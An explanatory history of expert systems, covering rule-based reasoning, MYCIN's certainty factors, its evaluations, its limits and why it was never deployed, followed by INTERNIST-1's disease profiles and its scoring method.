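# Expert systems in medical diagnosis and trading from the 1970s to the 1990s, and the safety questions they raised

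## What an expert system is and how it reasons

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in one field, such as bacterial infections, credit card purchases or the assembly of computers, by applying knowledge taken from human specialists. Universities built the first of these programs in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies sold them widely in the 1980s. During the 1990s the name became less popular, while many of the techniques became part of ordinary business software. Some expert systems ran every day for years, while others matched specialists in careful tests but never went into service.

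Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), who reviewed several working projects in *Expert Systems*, took the word "expert" to imply narrowness as much as competence, and thought that the programs often succeeded because they were narrow. Their rule of thumb was to pick a task that takes a specialist an hour or two. Simpler software could probably handle a shorter task, and a longer one probably drew on too much knowledge, without clear limits. They also warned builders against tasks that depend heavily on common sense.

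### Knowledge kept apart from the program

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the field, and the inference engine applies them to a particular case, such as one patient or one order. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in a 1984 book by a Stanford University group that built several early systems, gives the usual form of a rule: if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence for C. The engine contains only a procedure for linking such rules, with no medical or engineering knowledge of its own.

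Almost any program embodies knowledge, so Bobrow and colleagues used payroll software to show how an expert system differs. In an ordinary payroll program, programmers write the tax rules into the instructions for calculating pay. If an employee wants to know how much tax two more deductions would save, someone has to recode the program. If the tax rules were in a separate knowledge base, the same statements could be used both to calculate pay and to answer the employee's question.

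The Stanford group came to this separation partly because facts written into a program's code were a nuisance to change. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of their book, describes an early version of DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. It held the atomic weight of carbon inside a function that returned 12, and the programmers had to edit the function for every new element or isotope. After they moved such facts into simple lists of properties, adding one was trivial. Peter Norvig of Google made the general point at a 2018 meeting of the field's pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). He compared an ordinary program to a cake recipe, which works when the programmer already knows every step. With rules, the programmer can add another one without restructuring the rest.

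This separation also made it easy for a program to explain its conclusions. If a specialist wrote a rule in the specialty's own terms, the program could print that rule as its reason. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the two scientists who started DENDRAL, told the same meeting that an audience member had once defined an expert system for him as "a program that can explain itself". He thought this was a good alternative to his own definition.

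### Forward and backward chaining

The four rules below, invented for illustration, deal with a house whose heating has gone off.

1. If the radiators are cold and the boiler's display is dark, then the boiler has no power.
2. If the boiler has no power and the house lights work, then the fault is in the boiler's own circuit.
3. If the fault is in the boiler's own circuit and the fuse in that circuit has blown, then replace the fuse.
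4. If the radiators are cold, the display is lit and the pressure gauge reads below 1 bar, then top up the water.

Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies every rule whose conditions they meet. Suppose the owner has typed in that the radiators are cold, the display is dark, the lights work and a fuse has blown. The first two facts satisfy rule 1, so the engine adds the fact that the boiler has no power. This fact and the working lights satisfy rule 2, which places the fault in the boiler's own circuit, and rule 3 then gives the advice to replace the fuse. Rule 4 never applies, because the display is dark. The engine stops when no rule adds anything new.

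The program requested no further facts as it ran. This works well when the facts arrive together, on an order form or from an instrument, but less well for the owner. If the owner had not thought to check the fuse, the program would have stopped after rule 2 without indicating that this check could settle the matter.

Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for the rules and facts that would establish it. Here the engine takes "replace the fuse" as its goal and finds that rule 3 leads there. Rule 3 requires a fault in the boiler's own circuit, which is the conclusion of rule 2. Rule 2 requires a boiler without power, which is the conclusion of rule 1. Rule 1 requires cold radiators, and since no rule concludes anything about radiators, the program asks the user, "Are the radiators cold?" After a yes it asks, "Is the display dark?" Another yes establishes that the boiler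 has no power, so the engine returns to rule 2 and asks, "Do the house lights work?" After a third yes it returns to rule 3 and asks, "Has the fuse blown?" A final yes leads to the same advice as before, without a question about the pressure gauge.

If the owner answers that the display is lit, rule 1 fails, and rules 2 and 3 fail with it. The engine stops considering the fuse, without asking the owner to look at it, and tries the other possible conclusion, topping up the water. It already has two of the three facts for rule 4, so it asks only about the gauge.

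*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the Stanford book, lists simplicity and the way it focuses questions as the main virtues of backward chaining, and treats the two methods as logically equivalent in the conclusions they can reach. The main drawback of backward chaining is that the program controls the conversation, so a user who can see that a line of questioning will lead nowhere cannot interrupt with the fact that would end it.

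### Answering "why do you ask?"

Suppose the program asks about the house lights and the owner types WHY. The program prints rule 2, which the engine is working on. If the owner types WHY again, the program prints rule 3, for which the engine needed the conclusion of rule 2. The owner can also type HOW to find out how the program established that the boiler has no power, and the program prints rule 1, which led to that conclusion. To give these answers, the program only has to keep a list of the rules it has called on and read up or down the list.

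The program's explanations are limited to what its rules contain, though. None of the four rules states that a display runs on electricity, so the program cannot explain to an owner why a dark display matters. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes such knowledge as "compiled" because a rule links A directly to B and leaves out the steps between. The if-then form also doesn't show whether a rule states a definition, a cause, a practitioner's rule of thumb or a coincidence in one hospital's records. The Stanford group found that its rules could support good advice and still be poor material for teaching students.

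### Knowledge engineering and why it was slow

Knowledge engineering is drawing out a specialist's knowledge and writing it in a form a program can use. Feigenbaum coined the term, basing it on Donald Michie's phrase "epistemological engineering". A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, settled on the concepts and vocabulary, wrote a first set of rules and then spent most of the remaining time correcting them.

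*Knowledge Engineering* describes that last stage as a loop. The specialist says which rules to add or change, and the engineer makes the changes, then reruns old cases to check that previously correct answers are still correct. The engineer takes any problems back to the specialist. If the old cases pass, the specialist tries new ones until something goes wrong, and the loop starts again. According to the chapter, the time this took was one of the key problems in building an expert system.

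Language caused part of the delay. Specialists simplify their terms when they explain their work to a novice, and the simplified terms are probably too loose for solving hard problems, so the engineer had to learn a good deal of the field first. Specialists also leave things out, which is why Bobrow and colleagues advised watching them solve real cases. For Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path inside copiers, the team wrote a document of more than 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, before anyone wrote code. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following the document exactly, which revealed some of the knowledge that the designers had used without mentioning it.

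Specialists also disagreed with one another. The builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements of tilted rock strata in oil wells, found late in the project that their first expert worked in a very different style from several of his colleagues. The Stanford group had assumed that rules were independent enough for a specialist to write a new one without examining the others. But some specialists did better when they could compare it with similar rules, and at times they had to understand how the engine would use it. Encoding the knowledge was also only part of the job. In the Dipmeter Advisor, the rules and the inference engine together took up about 30 percent of the program's memory, while the user interface took up 42 percent.

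Bobrow and colleagues estimated that a system fit for real use might take tens of person-years to build. The Stanford group tried to let specialists enter their knowledge without going through an engineer, but reported that these attempts had largely failed. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore looked back on two systems built from interviews with an expert and called acquiring knowledge a "crucial bottleneck".

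### Shells and the commercial boom

If the engine contains nothing about the field, one set of rules should be replaceable with another. A shell is an inference engine sold or reused without a knowledge base, so that rules for a new field can be added. The first shell came from MYCIN, the Stanford group's antibiotic adviser. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how Bill van Melle began in 1974 to test whether the engine was general, using a 1975 Pontiac service manual. He wrote fifteen rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn, and they worked. The test also exposed a few of the programmers' shortcuts, such as using the word "organism" in the code to mean "cause".

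The result was EMYCIN, short for "essential MYCIN". *The Emycin Manual* (van Melle, Scott and colleagues) says that it supplied backward chaining and an explanation facility for whatever rules its users wrote. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reported consultation programs in several areas of medicine and one of engineering. EMYCIN suited diagnosis, where the program weighs one fixed set of data against a list of possible answers, but it was poorly suited to planning or continuous monitoring. Users of a shell like EMYCIN also still had to supply the knowledge themselves, which was the slow part of building an expert system.

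DENDRAL began at Stanford in the mid-1960s, and expert systems remained mostly in universities through the 1970s. In the 1980s, firms such as Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and Inference Corporation began selling shells and consulting services, while IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Senator writes that selling shells without built-in knowledge was a poor business because customers wanted the knowledge included.

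### Knowledge from records, and from text

Hand-written rules were one of several ways to get knowledge into a program. Another was to compute it from past cases, as statistical programs do. In another invented example, a blown fuse was the cause in 40 of 200 earlier calls to houses with cold radiators. The display was dark in 38 of those 40 houses and in 16 of the other 160. Since 38 of the 54 houses with a dark display had a blown fuse, the program gives a probability of 38/54, or about 70 percent, that the next such house has one too. This method requires someone to collect records rather than interview a heating engineer, and the figure holds only for houses much like those in the records.

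A neural network also learns from past cases, but it stores nothing as easy to read as a count. It consists of many simple units, each combining numbers from other units according to the weights on its connections. Training runs past cases through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the right answer. A trained network may be accurate, but it contains no rule that can be printed to explain its output. Feigenbaum once described to a California Supreme Court justice the explanation a neural network would produce for a car crash. The justice told him that it would not do, because lawyers and judges "need stories."

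A language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a very large neural network trained on general text instead of one field's case records, and it can answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. Senator describes it as another way of capturing knowledge, far more extensive than hand-written rules but uncurated and possibly wrong. A specialist can read an expert system's rules one at a time and remove a bad one, but a language model's knowledge is spread across a vast number of weights that people can hardly examine.

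### Brittleness

Brittleness is a program's tendency to fail abruptly and without warning on cases outside the field it was built for. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness and the labour of acquiring knowledge as the two main limits on building large software. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, used "brittle" for two faults. Such programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually fail to recognise their own limits. The second fault is more dangerous in use. An inference engine tests whether the conditions of a rule hold, but it does not test whether the case belongs to the field unless somebody has written a rule for that, so a worthless answer can look the same as a sound one. McCarthy blamed the lack of common sense, which human specialists apply to every case without noticing. The textbook glossary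 Terms from Artificial Intelligence also uses the word for trained systems, including language models, that meet something their training data did not cover.

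## MYCIN, an antibiotic adviser that matched specialists and was never used on the wards

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious bacterial infections. Work on it began at Stanford University in 1972. Its founders were Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and Stanley Cohen, the medical school's chief of clinical pharmacology. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they first planned a program that would monitor the hospital's prescriptions and warn of poor ones. They would have had to link three hospital computers and give the program a specialist's knowledge so it could judge prescriptions. With the same knowledge, a program could advise a doctor who typed in the facts, so they built an adviser instead. The name comes from the suffix "-mycin", which many antibiotic names share.

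MYCIN's developers had reason to think that doctors needed help. In a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti, a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the antibiotics given to 340 patients in a community hospital. The panel judged 13 percent of the decisions rational and 66 percent clearly irrational. Half of the irrationally treated patients did need an antibiotic, and the most common error in treating them was giving a drug unsuited to their condition.

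Choosing an antibiotic is hard because the doctor may have to do it before knowing which bacterium is causing the infection. A laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify the bacterium, and a patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, may be too ill to wait. So the doctor picks drugs that will work against all the likely bacteria, which specialists call "covering" for them. MYCIN had 200 rules for this in 1975, when it dealt with bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), and almost 500 by 1978, after the team had added meningitis.

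### One consultation

*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) gives rule 36 as an example. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN stored the rule as a few lines of Lisp code and could translate it into English for the user.

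*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a whole session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man treated at Stanford in 1977, whose doctors did not use the program's advice. The engine's goal was a prescription. Rule 92, which covers that goal, required a list of the organisms that needed treatment, so the engine worked backward to the facts that would supply the list.

MYCIN first asked for the patient's name, age, sex and race, and corrected the user's "MAEL" to "MALE". The user then entered a sample of spinal fluid in which the laboratory had so far seen no bacteria. With no organism to identify, the program had to rely on the patient's condition. It asked about headaches and signs of nerve trouble, and when the user answered yes to both, it treated the case as meningitis. It then asked about tuberculosis, rashes, weakened immunity and the cell counts in the spinal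 fluid.

Question 35 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY, and the program printed rule 545 with the five conditions it had already established: the infection was meningitis, the stain had shown no organisms, the infection was bacterial, the patient had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, the rule would give evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5) and two other bacteria. When the user asked HOW the program had established that the infection was bacterial, it listed seven rules by number, with the strength of the evidence beside each. When the user asked the same question about the patient's age, it printed that the user had entered 34 at question 2.

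The user answered yes to question 35 and later to a question about serious burns. The rule behind the burns question gives evidence of 0.5 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the Stanford group, explains that other bacteria can infect burns too, but the rule singles out *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The number therefore combined how likely the organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss.

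After 39 questions, the program had four bacteria to cover: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and *Diplococcus pneumoniae*.

### From bacteria to drugs

Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints two of the drug rules. One ranks the choices against *Bacteroides*, from clindamycin at 0.99 down to carbenicillin at 0.27. The other rules out five antibiotics whenever the patient has meningitis. The rule doesn't include a reason, though doctors treating meningitis have to consider whether a drug can pass from the blood into the brain. One of the five is cephalothin, which the man in the typescript had been receiving for a week when his doctors took the spinal fluid sample.

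The program's last four questions were about nerve signs, allergies, kidney function and weight. It then looked for a treatment that would cover all four bacteria with as few drugs and side effects as possible. Based on the patient's weight of 70 kilograms, it recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight. It warned against mixing the two in one bottle, because penicillins in high concentration can inactivate drugs like gentamicin. When the user asked for a plan without ampicillin, the program replaced it with penicillin and rated the two plans as equivalent.

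Users could also question the program afterward in simple English. In an example from van Melle, a user asks why it has ruled out streptococcus. The program replies that rule 33 could have led to streptococcus but requires a round organism. It had already recorded a different shape, so it never tried the rule.

### The arithmetic of certainty factors

The numbers attached to rules and conclusions, called certainty factors, express how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. They run from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The team introduced them because its specialists rarely stated a rule as a certainty, instead using phrases like "suggests" or "lends credence to".

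To apply a rule, the program multiplied the rule's strength by the certainty factor of its weakest premise. If the laboratory was sure of an organism's stain and shape, but the evidence that it was anaerobic amounted to only 0.5, Rule 36 supported *Bacteroides* at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If a premise's certainty factor was 0.2 or lower, the program dropped the rule, mainly to spare the doctor questions that could make little difference.

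When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the program combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. The second rule closes half the gap between 0.6 and 1, which represents certainty. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

The typescript shows both steps. The certainty factor for a bacterial infection was 0.98, and rule 545 supports *E. coli* at 0.75. The product is 0.735, which the program printed as 0.74. Rule 557 then raised the figure to 0.93. The typescript does not give that rule's strength, but a second contribution of 0.735 would produce this result.

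Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. At first the program added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favorable rules might bring a diagnosis to 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold, and the program would discard it. Around 1977 William van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two figures. The same evidence then gave 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99.

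Another weakness was that many weak rules could add up to near certainty. Ten rules with a certainty of 0.3 each, for example, combined to 0.97. The team knew this but left the formula alone because the problem never became serious in infectious disease.

### The objection from probability theory

Shortliffe and Buchanan offered certainty factors as an alternative to probability, partly because nobody had the data to estimate all the probabilities that a standard calculation requires. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the method was in fact probability theory with a strong, unstated assumption.

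On the original definition, the certainty factor of a favorable finding is the share of the remaining doubt that it removes. If P(h) is the probability of a disease before the finding and P(h|e) the probability after it, then

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

A finding that raises the probability of a disease from 20 percent to 80 percent removes 60 of the 80 percentage points of doubt, so its certainty factor is 0.75. The formula *a* + *b*(1 − *a*) follows from this definition if the two findings are independent, meaning that the presence of one does not change the probability of the other. This must hold among patients in general, among those with the disease, and among those without it. Real symptoms are seldom independent. Fever and a high white cell count, for instance, tend to occur together because infections cause both.

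Adams worked out how much the assumption would restrict the people writing rules. Suppose that one patient in eleven has a disease and that a finding with a certainty factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 8 in 11. If a second finding is independent, it multiplies the probability by the same factor whether or not the first is present. Since the probability cannot exceed 1, that factor can be at most 11/8. On its own, the second finding could therefore raise the probability from 1 in 11 to no more than 1 in 8, which is a certainty factor of about 0.04. A specialist who gave the second rule a certainty factor of 0.5 would unknowingly contradict the theory.

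Certainty factors could also rank diseases in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80 to 90 percent and another from 20 to 80 percent, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75. The less likely disease ranks higher because the factor measures the change in belief rather than the final probability.

David Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them, and proposed new definitions that fit the formulas. Shortliffe himself came to favor belief networks, which he and Heckerman recommended in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. In a belief network, the builder states which findings depend on which and attaches probabilities to the links.

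MYCIN's builders thought these faults made very little difference to the treatment it advised. They had noticed many of them already, and in January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo outlining five alternative models. The team never put his preferred one into the program, partly for lack of time but mostly because the advice was already good. William Clancey and Greg Cooper then varied how finely the rules' certainty factors were graded. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by the group, reports that the program's decisions on the meningitis cases described below changed very little over a wide range of gradings.

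This is fair evidence that the exact numbers mattered little, though it came from the program's own builders. It is weaker evidence about the formula, which stayed the same throughout. A plausible reason for the result is that MYCIN had to pick a group of bacteria worth covering, and it handled a bacterium at 0.8 much like one at 0.9. Adams thought that the method survived because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and expected it to do worse in many other fields. The builders agreed that they would have doubted the method themselves if the program had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

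### Three tests of the advice

The team had outside judges evaluate MYCIN's advice three times. The first two studies each used 15 cases of bacteremia. In one, reported in Shortliffe's 1974 dissertation, five Stanford specialists read printouts of the program's questions and advice. In the other, ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, read the patients' charts. In both studies, the specialists approved of the program's advice in about 75 percent of cases, short of the 90 percent the team had hoped for.

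The 75 percent figure was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Also, no one had measured how often such specialists would approve of each other's prescriptions.

The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten past cases of meningitis from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN worked only from a written summary of each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and progress up to the point of treatment.

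Five infectious disease faculty members at Stanford, an infectious disease fellow, a resident and a medical student received the same summaries. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. The treatment the county hospital had actually given was the tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, wrote their own recommendation for each case. They then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the evaluators did not know that one prescriber was a program.

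| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable, out of 80 | Cases approved by a majority of evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
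| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent, against 65 for MYCIN. The differences among all ten prescribers were statistically significant, but MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so it is fairer to say that it matched the faculty than that it beat them. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the evaluators wanted a different drug or a second one until the laboratory had identified the organism. Five of the seven missed pathogens came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis.

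The treatment actually given also won majority approval in seven cases and missed nothing. The county doctors did this partly by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues count it in MYCIN's favor that it prescribed fewer drugs, since unnecessary antibiotics cause side effects and further infections, but they acknowledge that a doctor can stop the extra drugs once the results arrive.

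Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. They kept it small because each evaluator had to study ten complicated patients and rate 100 prescriptions. How the cases were prepared matters as much as their number. Before MYCIN received a case, people had examined the patient, ordered the tests, noticed what was relevant and written a summary. The study tested how well the program reasoned from facts that others had collected, not whether a doctor on a busy ward would have supplied them.

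Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the ratings and found that two randomly chosen evaluators would agree on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. He then scored each evaluator's own recommendations by the opinions of the other seven. The evaluators averaged about 70 percent, and half of them scored higher than any of the ten prescribers, including MYCIN. So MYCIN matched Stanford's specialists, but some of the national authorities who judged it probably did better.

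All this makes the bacteremia results look better than they did at the time. The earlier 75 percent was a rate of majority approval, so it should be compared with MYCIN's 70 percent on meningitis and the Stanford faculty's 30 to 50 percent. Experts in the field disagree so much that probably no prescriber could have reached the team's target of 90 percent. None of the three studies measured whether patients recovered. The builders had considered using outcomes but decided against it, because patients can die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one.

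### Why it never reached the wards

The team planned from the start to test MYCIN on the wards but never did, so no ward had the chance to reject it. The team stopped developing the infectious disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains why the builders gave up on a ward trial.

The largest obstacle was the time a consultation took. It usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and the number rose whenever the team extended the knowledge base. Few doctors wanted to type that many answers, and the builders admitted that few wanted to type at all. It was easier to telephone a specialist. Some questions were especially irritating because the answers were already on other computers in the same building. The team could have connected the machines by cable but did not think the expense was justified for a research program.

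Hardware was another problem. MYCIN was written in Interlisp, a version of Lisp that ran on large computers in research laboratories, which a ward was unlikely to own. To run it on smaller machines, the builders would have had to rewrite a big, complicated program, and they had little wish to. Even in 1984 they considered computers that ran Interlisp too expensive for the purpose. After the expense and the typing, a doctor would have received advice only on bacteremia and meningitis.

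Professional pride and the law also made doctors reluctant to use MYCIN. The program acted as the expert and the doctor had to ask it for help, and the builders found it hard to get doctors to accept this. Established legal guidelines discouraged prescribing a drug without understanding why it was appropriate, so a doctor who simply followed the program's advice might be negligent. Doctors in teaching hospitals had specialists nearby and did not want the help, so the team ended up designing for doctors outside the universities, whom it did not see day to day.

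Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, and after three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, MYCIN could get funding only for its computer science. By 1977 its medical collaborators were also leaving.

The builders had assumed that hospitals would adopt a program that met a real need well, an assumption they later called "naive". Their next programs required less work from the user. ONCOCIN, an adviser on cancer treatment, took its data from the flow sheet on which doctors recorded each patient's progress. PUFF, a lung-test program built on MYCIN's shell, could read results directly from the instruments.

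### Cholera, a rusty car and common sense

Safety was also a question, and the 1979 study could not settle it because all of its cases were meningitis. In April 1981, Shortliffe ran the program informally on the case of a four-month-old baby in hospital at Stanford. Its output listed a virus as the most likely cause of the baby's meningitis and recommended repeating the spinal tap before giving any antibiotics. The baby's doctors had already started two. In an e-mail to a colleague, *what MYCIN says*, Shortliffe (1981) explained that the doctors had been as worried by a probable urinary infection as by the spinal fluid, and that MYCIN did not cover infections at other sites. The advice was defensible for meningitis alone, but the printout included no warning that the program had considered only the meningitis.

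John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made the same criticism using a more extreme case. In his 1984 paper on expert systems and common sense, he described telling MYCIN about a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would very likely die of cholera first, because the diarrhea causes fatal fluid loss. MYCIN had no rule about replacing fluid. It also worked from a single snapshot of the patient, so it could not compare the length of a treatment with the speed of a disease. McCarthy added that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhea.

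Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum gave a more comical example in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991). Someone describes a rusty old car with reddish-brown spots on its body to a program for diagnosing skin diseases. The program diagnoses measles because none of its rules checks that the patient is a person.

The cholera patient and the car were illustrations, not records of accidents. McCarthy did carry out one demonstration on MYCIN itself. He told it that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, the liquid that surrounds a baby in the womb, and the program accepted the answer. It had a rule stating that male patients are not pregnant, which the builders had added so that the program would not appear stupid by asking men about pregnancy. Evidently nothing linked that rule to the places a sample can come from. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls McCarthy's entry malicious,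 but adds that users without medical training, including one of the book's authors, had stumbled on similar faults through ignorance.

MYCIN's builders replied that they had assumed a cooperative and knowledgeable user. This is partly reasonable, as McCarthy conceded in his remark about the doctor. It also fits the baby's case, in which the doctors acted on what the program had left out. But the assumption makes the doctor responsible for noticing when a case is beyond the program's competence, and the doctors with the most to gain from MYCIN's advice were those with little experience of the infection in question.

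McCarthy and Lenat wanted to put the missing knowledge into the programs. McCarthy hoped to express everyday facts about time, events and their effects in formal logic, so that any program could use them. Lenat's project, CYC, aimed to enter an enormous number of such facts by hand. A specialist program could then use general knowledge, such as the fact that cars do not catch measles, when its own rules did not cover a case.

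The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith criticized the idea in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that they had passed over the hard questions about what knowledge is, and that the meaning of a statement depends on the situation in which someone uses it, which written facts alone do not capture. The idea was also difficult in practice, because writing down knowledge had been the slowest part of building MYCIN, even though it covered only a small area of medicine with willing experts and a settled vocabulary. Common sense has no such boundaries, and CYC's staff were still adding to the system decades later.

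## INTERNIST-1 and QMR, programs for the whole of internal medicine

While the Stanford group limited MYCIN to a few kinds of infection, Jack Myers and Harry Pople at the University of Pittsburgh were building INTERNIST-1 to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine, the specialty that covers most non-surgical illness in adults. INTERNIST-1 did not recommend treatment, which remained the doctor's decision.

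Myers had chaired Pittsburgh's department of medicine from 1955 to 1970, and doctors elsewhere sent him their hardest cases. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he gave two reasons for the project. Internal medicine had grown too large for anyone to know all of it, and a busy doctor could know every relevant fact about a disease and still not think of it, especially if it was rare. A computer's memory would clearly help with the amount of knowledge, and he wondered if a program could also remind doctors of diseases they had overlooked.

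Pople was a computer scientist who knew no medicine, so Myers worked through dozens of published cases aloud, explaining what each fact meant to him. Pople's first program followed these explanations closely, but it contained so much anatomy and physiology that it ran slowly and got stuck in loops. They abandoned it after about a year. The replacement linked findings directly to diseases and left out most of the steps in between. Randolph Miller, a medical student who had learned to program in high school, joined them in 1973.

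### Weeks of reading for each disease

INTERNIST-1's knowledge base consisted mainly of disease profiles. Each profile listed the findings doctors had reported in patients with the disease, including symptoms, laboratory results and facts such as age. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, describes how volunteers, many of them medical students, wrote the profiles. A volunteer read textbooks, then 50 to 250 journal articles, and asked specialists about anything still unclear. This usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. A finding went into the profile only if two separate groups had observed it in their own patients. The average profile had 85 findings.

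Myers then led a seminar on the draft and tested it on a textbook case and several harder ones. If the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, he looked for a gap in the profile, but he filled it only if the medical literature supported the change. This stopped the team from adjusting profiles just to get particular test cases right.

By 1982 the program had more than 500 profiles, using about 3,550 different findings. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, estimated that the work had taken 15 person-years. Even at two weeks each, 500 profiles would take about 20 person-years, so the estimate of 15 probably omits some of the volunteers' time. Miller estimated the total by 2010 at about 50 person-years.

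The job was feasible partly because the program did not recommend treatments. The best treatment for a disease can change within a few years, but by Miller's estimate only 1 to 3 percent of the known findings in a typical profile changed each year. The method also seems to have depended less on Myers than one might expect. In the early 1990s Nunzia Giuse and colleagues gave doctors at seven sites the same 109 articles on perinephric abscess, a pocket of pus beside the kidney, and the doctors wrote very similar profiles.

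### Three numbers for every finding

Each finding in a profile had two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, showed how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, showed how often patients with the disease have the finding. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever had a frequency of 4 because most patients have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because many other illnesses also cause it.

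A third number, the import, depended only on the finding, not on the disease. It ran from 1 to 5 and measured how much the finding needed explaining. Loss of appetite had an import of 1, and a massively enlarged spleen 5.

The frequencies came from the literature, while the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgment of Myers and other senior doctors. The program converted all three into points:

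| Value | Evoking strength, if the finding is present | Frequency, if the finding is absent | Import, if the disease does not explain the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | not used | not used |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has jaundice and itching but no fever, and the program is considering two invented diseases, A and B. Jaundice has an evoking strength of 2 for A and 3 for B. Itching, which has an import of 3, has an evoking strength of 3 for A but is not in B's profile. Fever has a frequency of 2 in A and 4 in B.

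Disease A gets 10 points for the jaundice and 20 for the itching, and loses 4 because the patient has no fever, for a total of 26. Disease B gets 20 for the jaundice, loses 10 because it cannot explain the itching, and loses 15 for the missing fever, for a total of −5.

### Which diseases compete, and what to ask next

INTERNIST-1 used a simple rule to decide whether a patient had only one of two suspected diseases or possibly both. It treated the diseases as competitors if one explained all the patient's findings that the other did. If disease A explained both of a patient's findings and disease B explained only one of them, jaundice, adding B to A would explain nothing more, so the two would compete. If the patient also had a swollen ankle that only B could explain, each disease would account for something the other could not, and the program would allow for the possibility that the patient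 had both.

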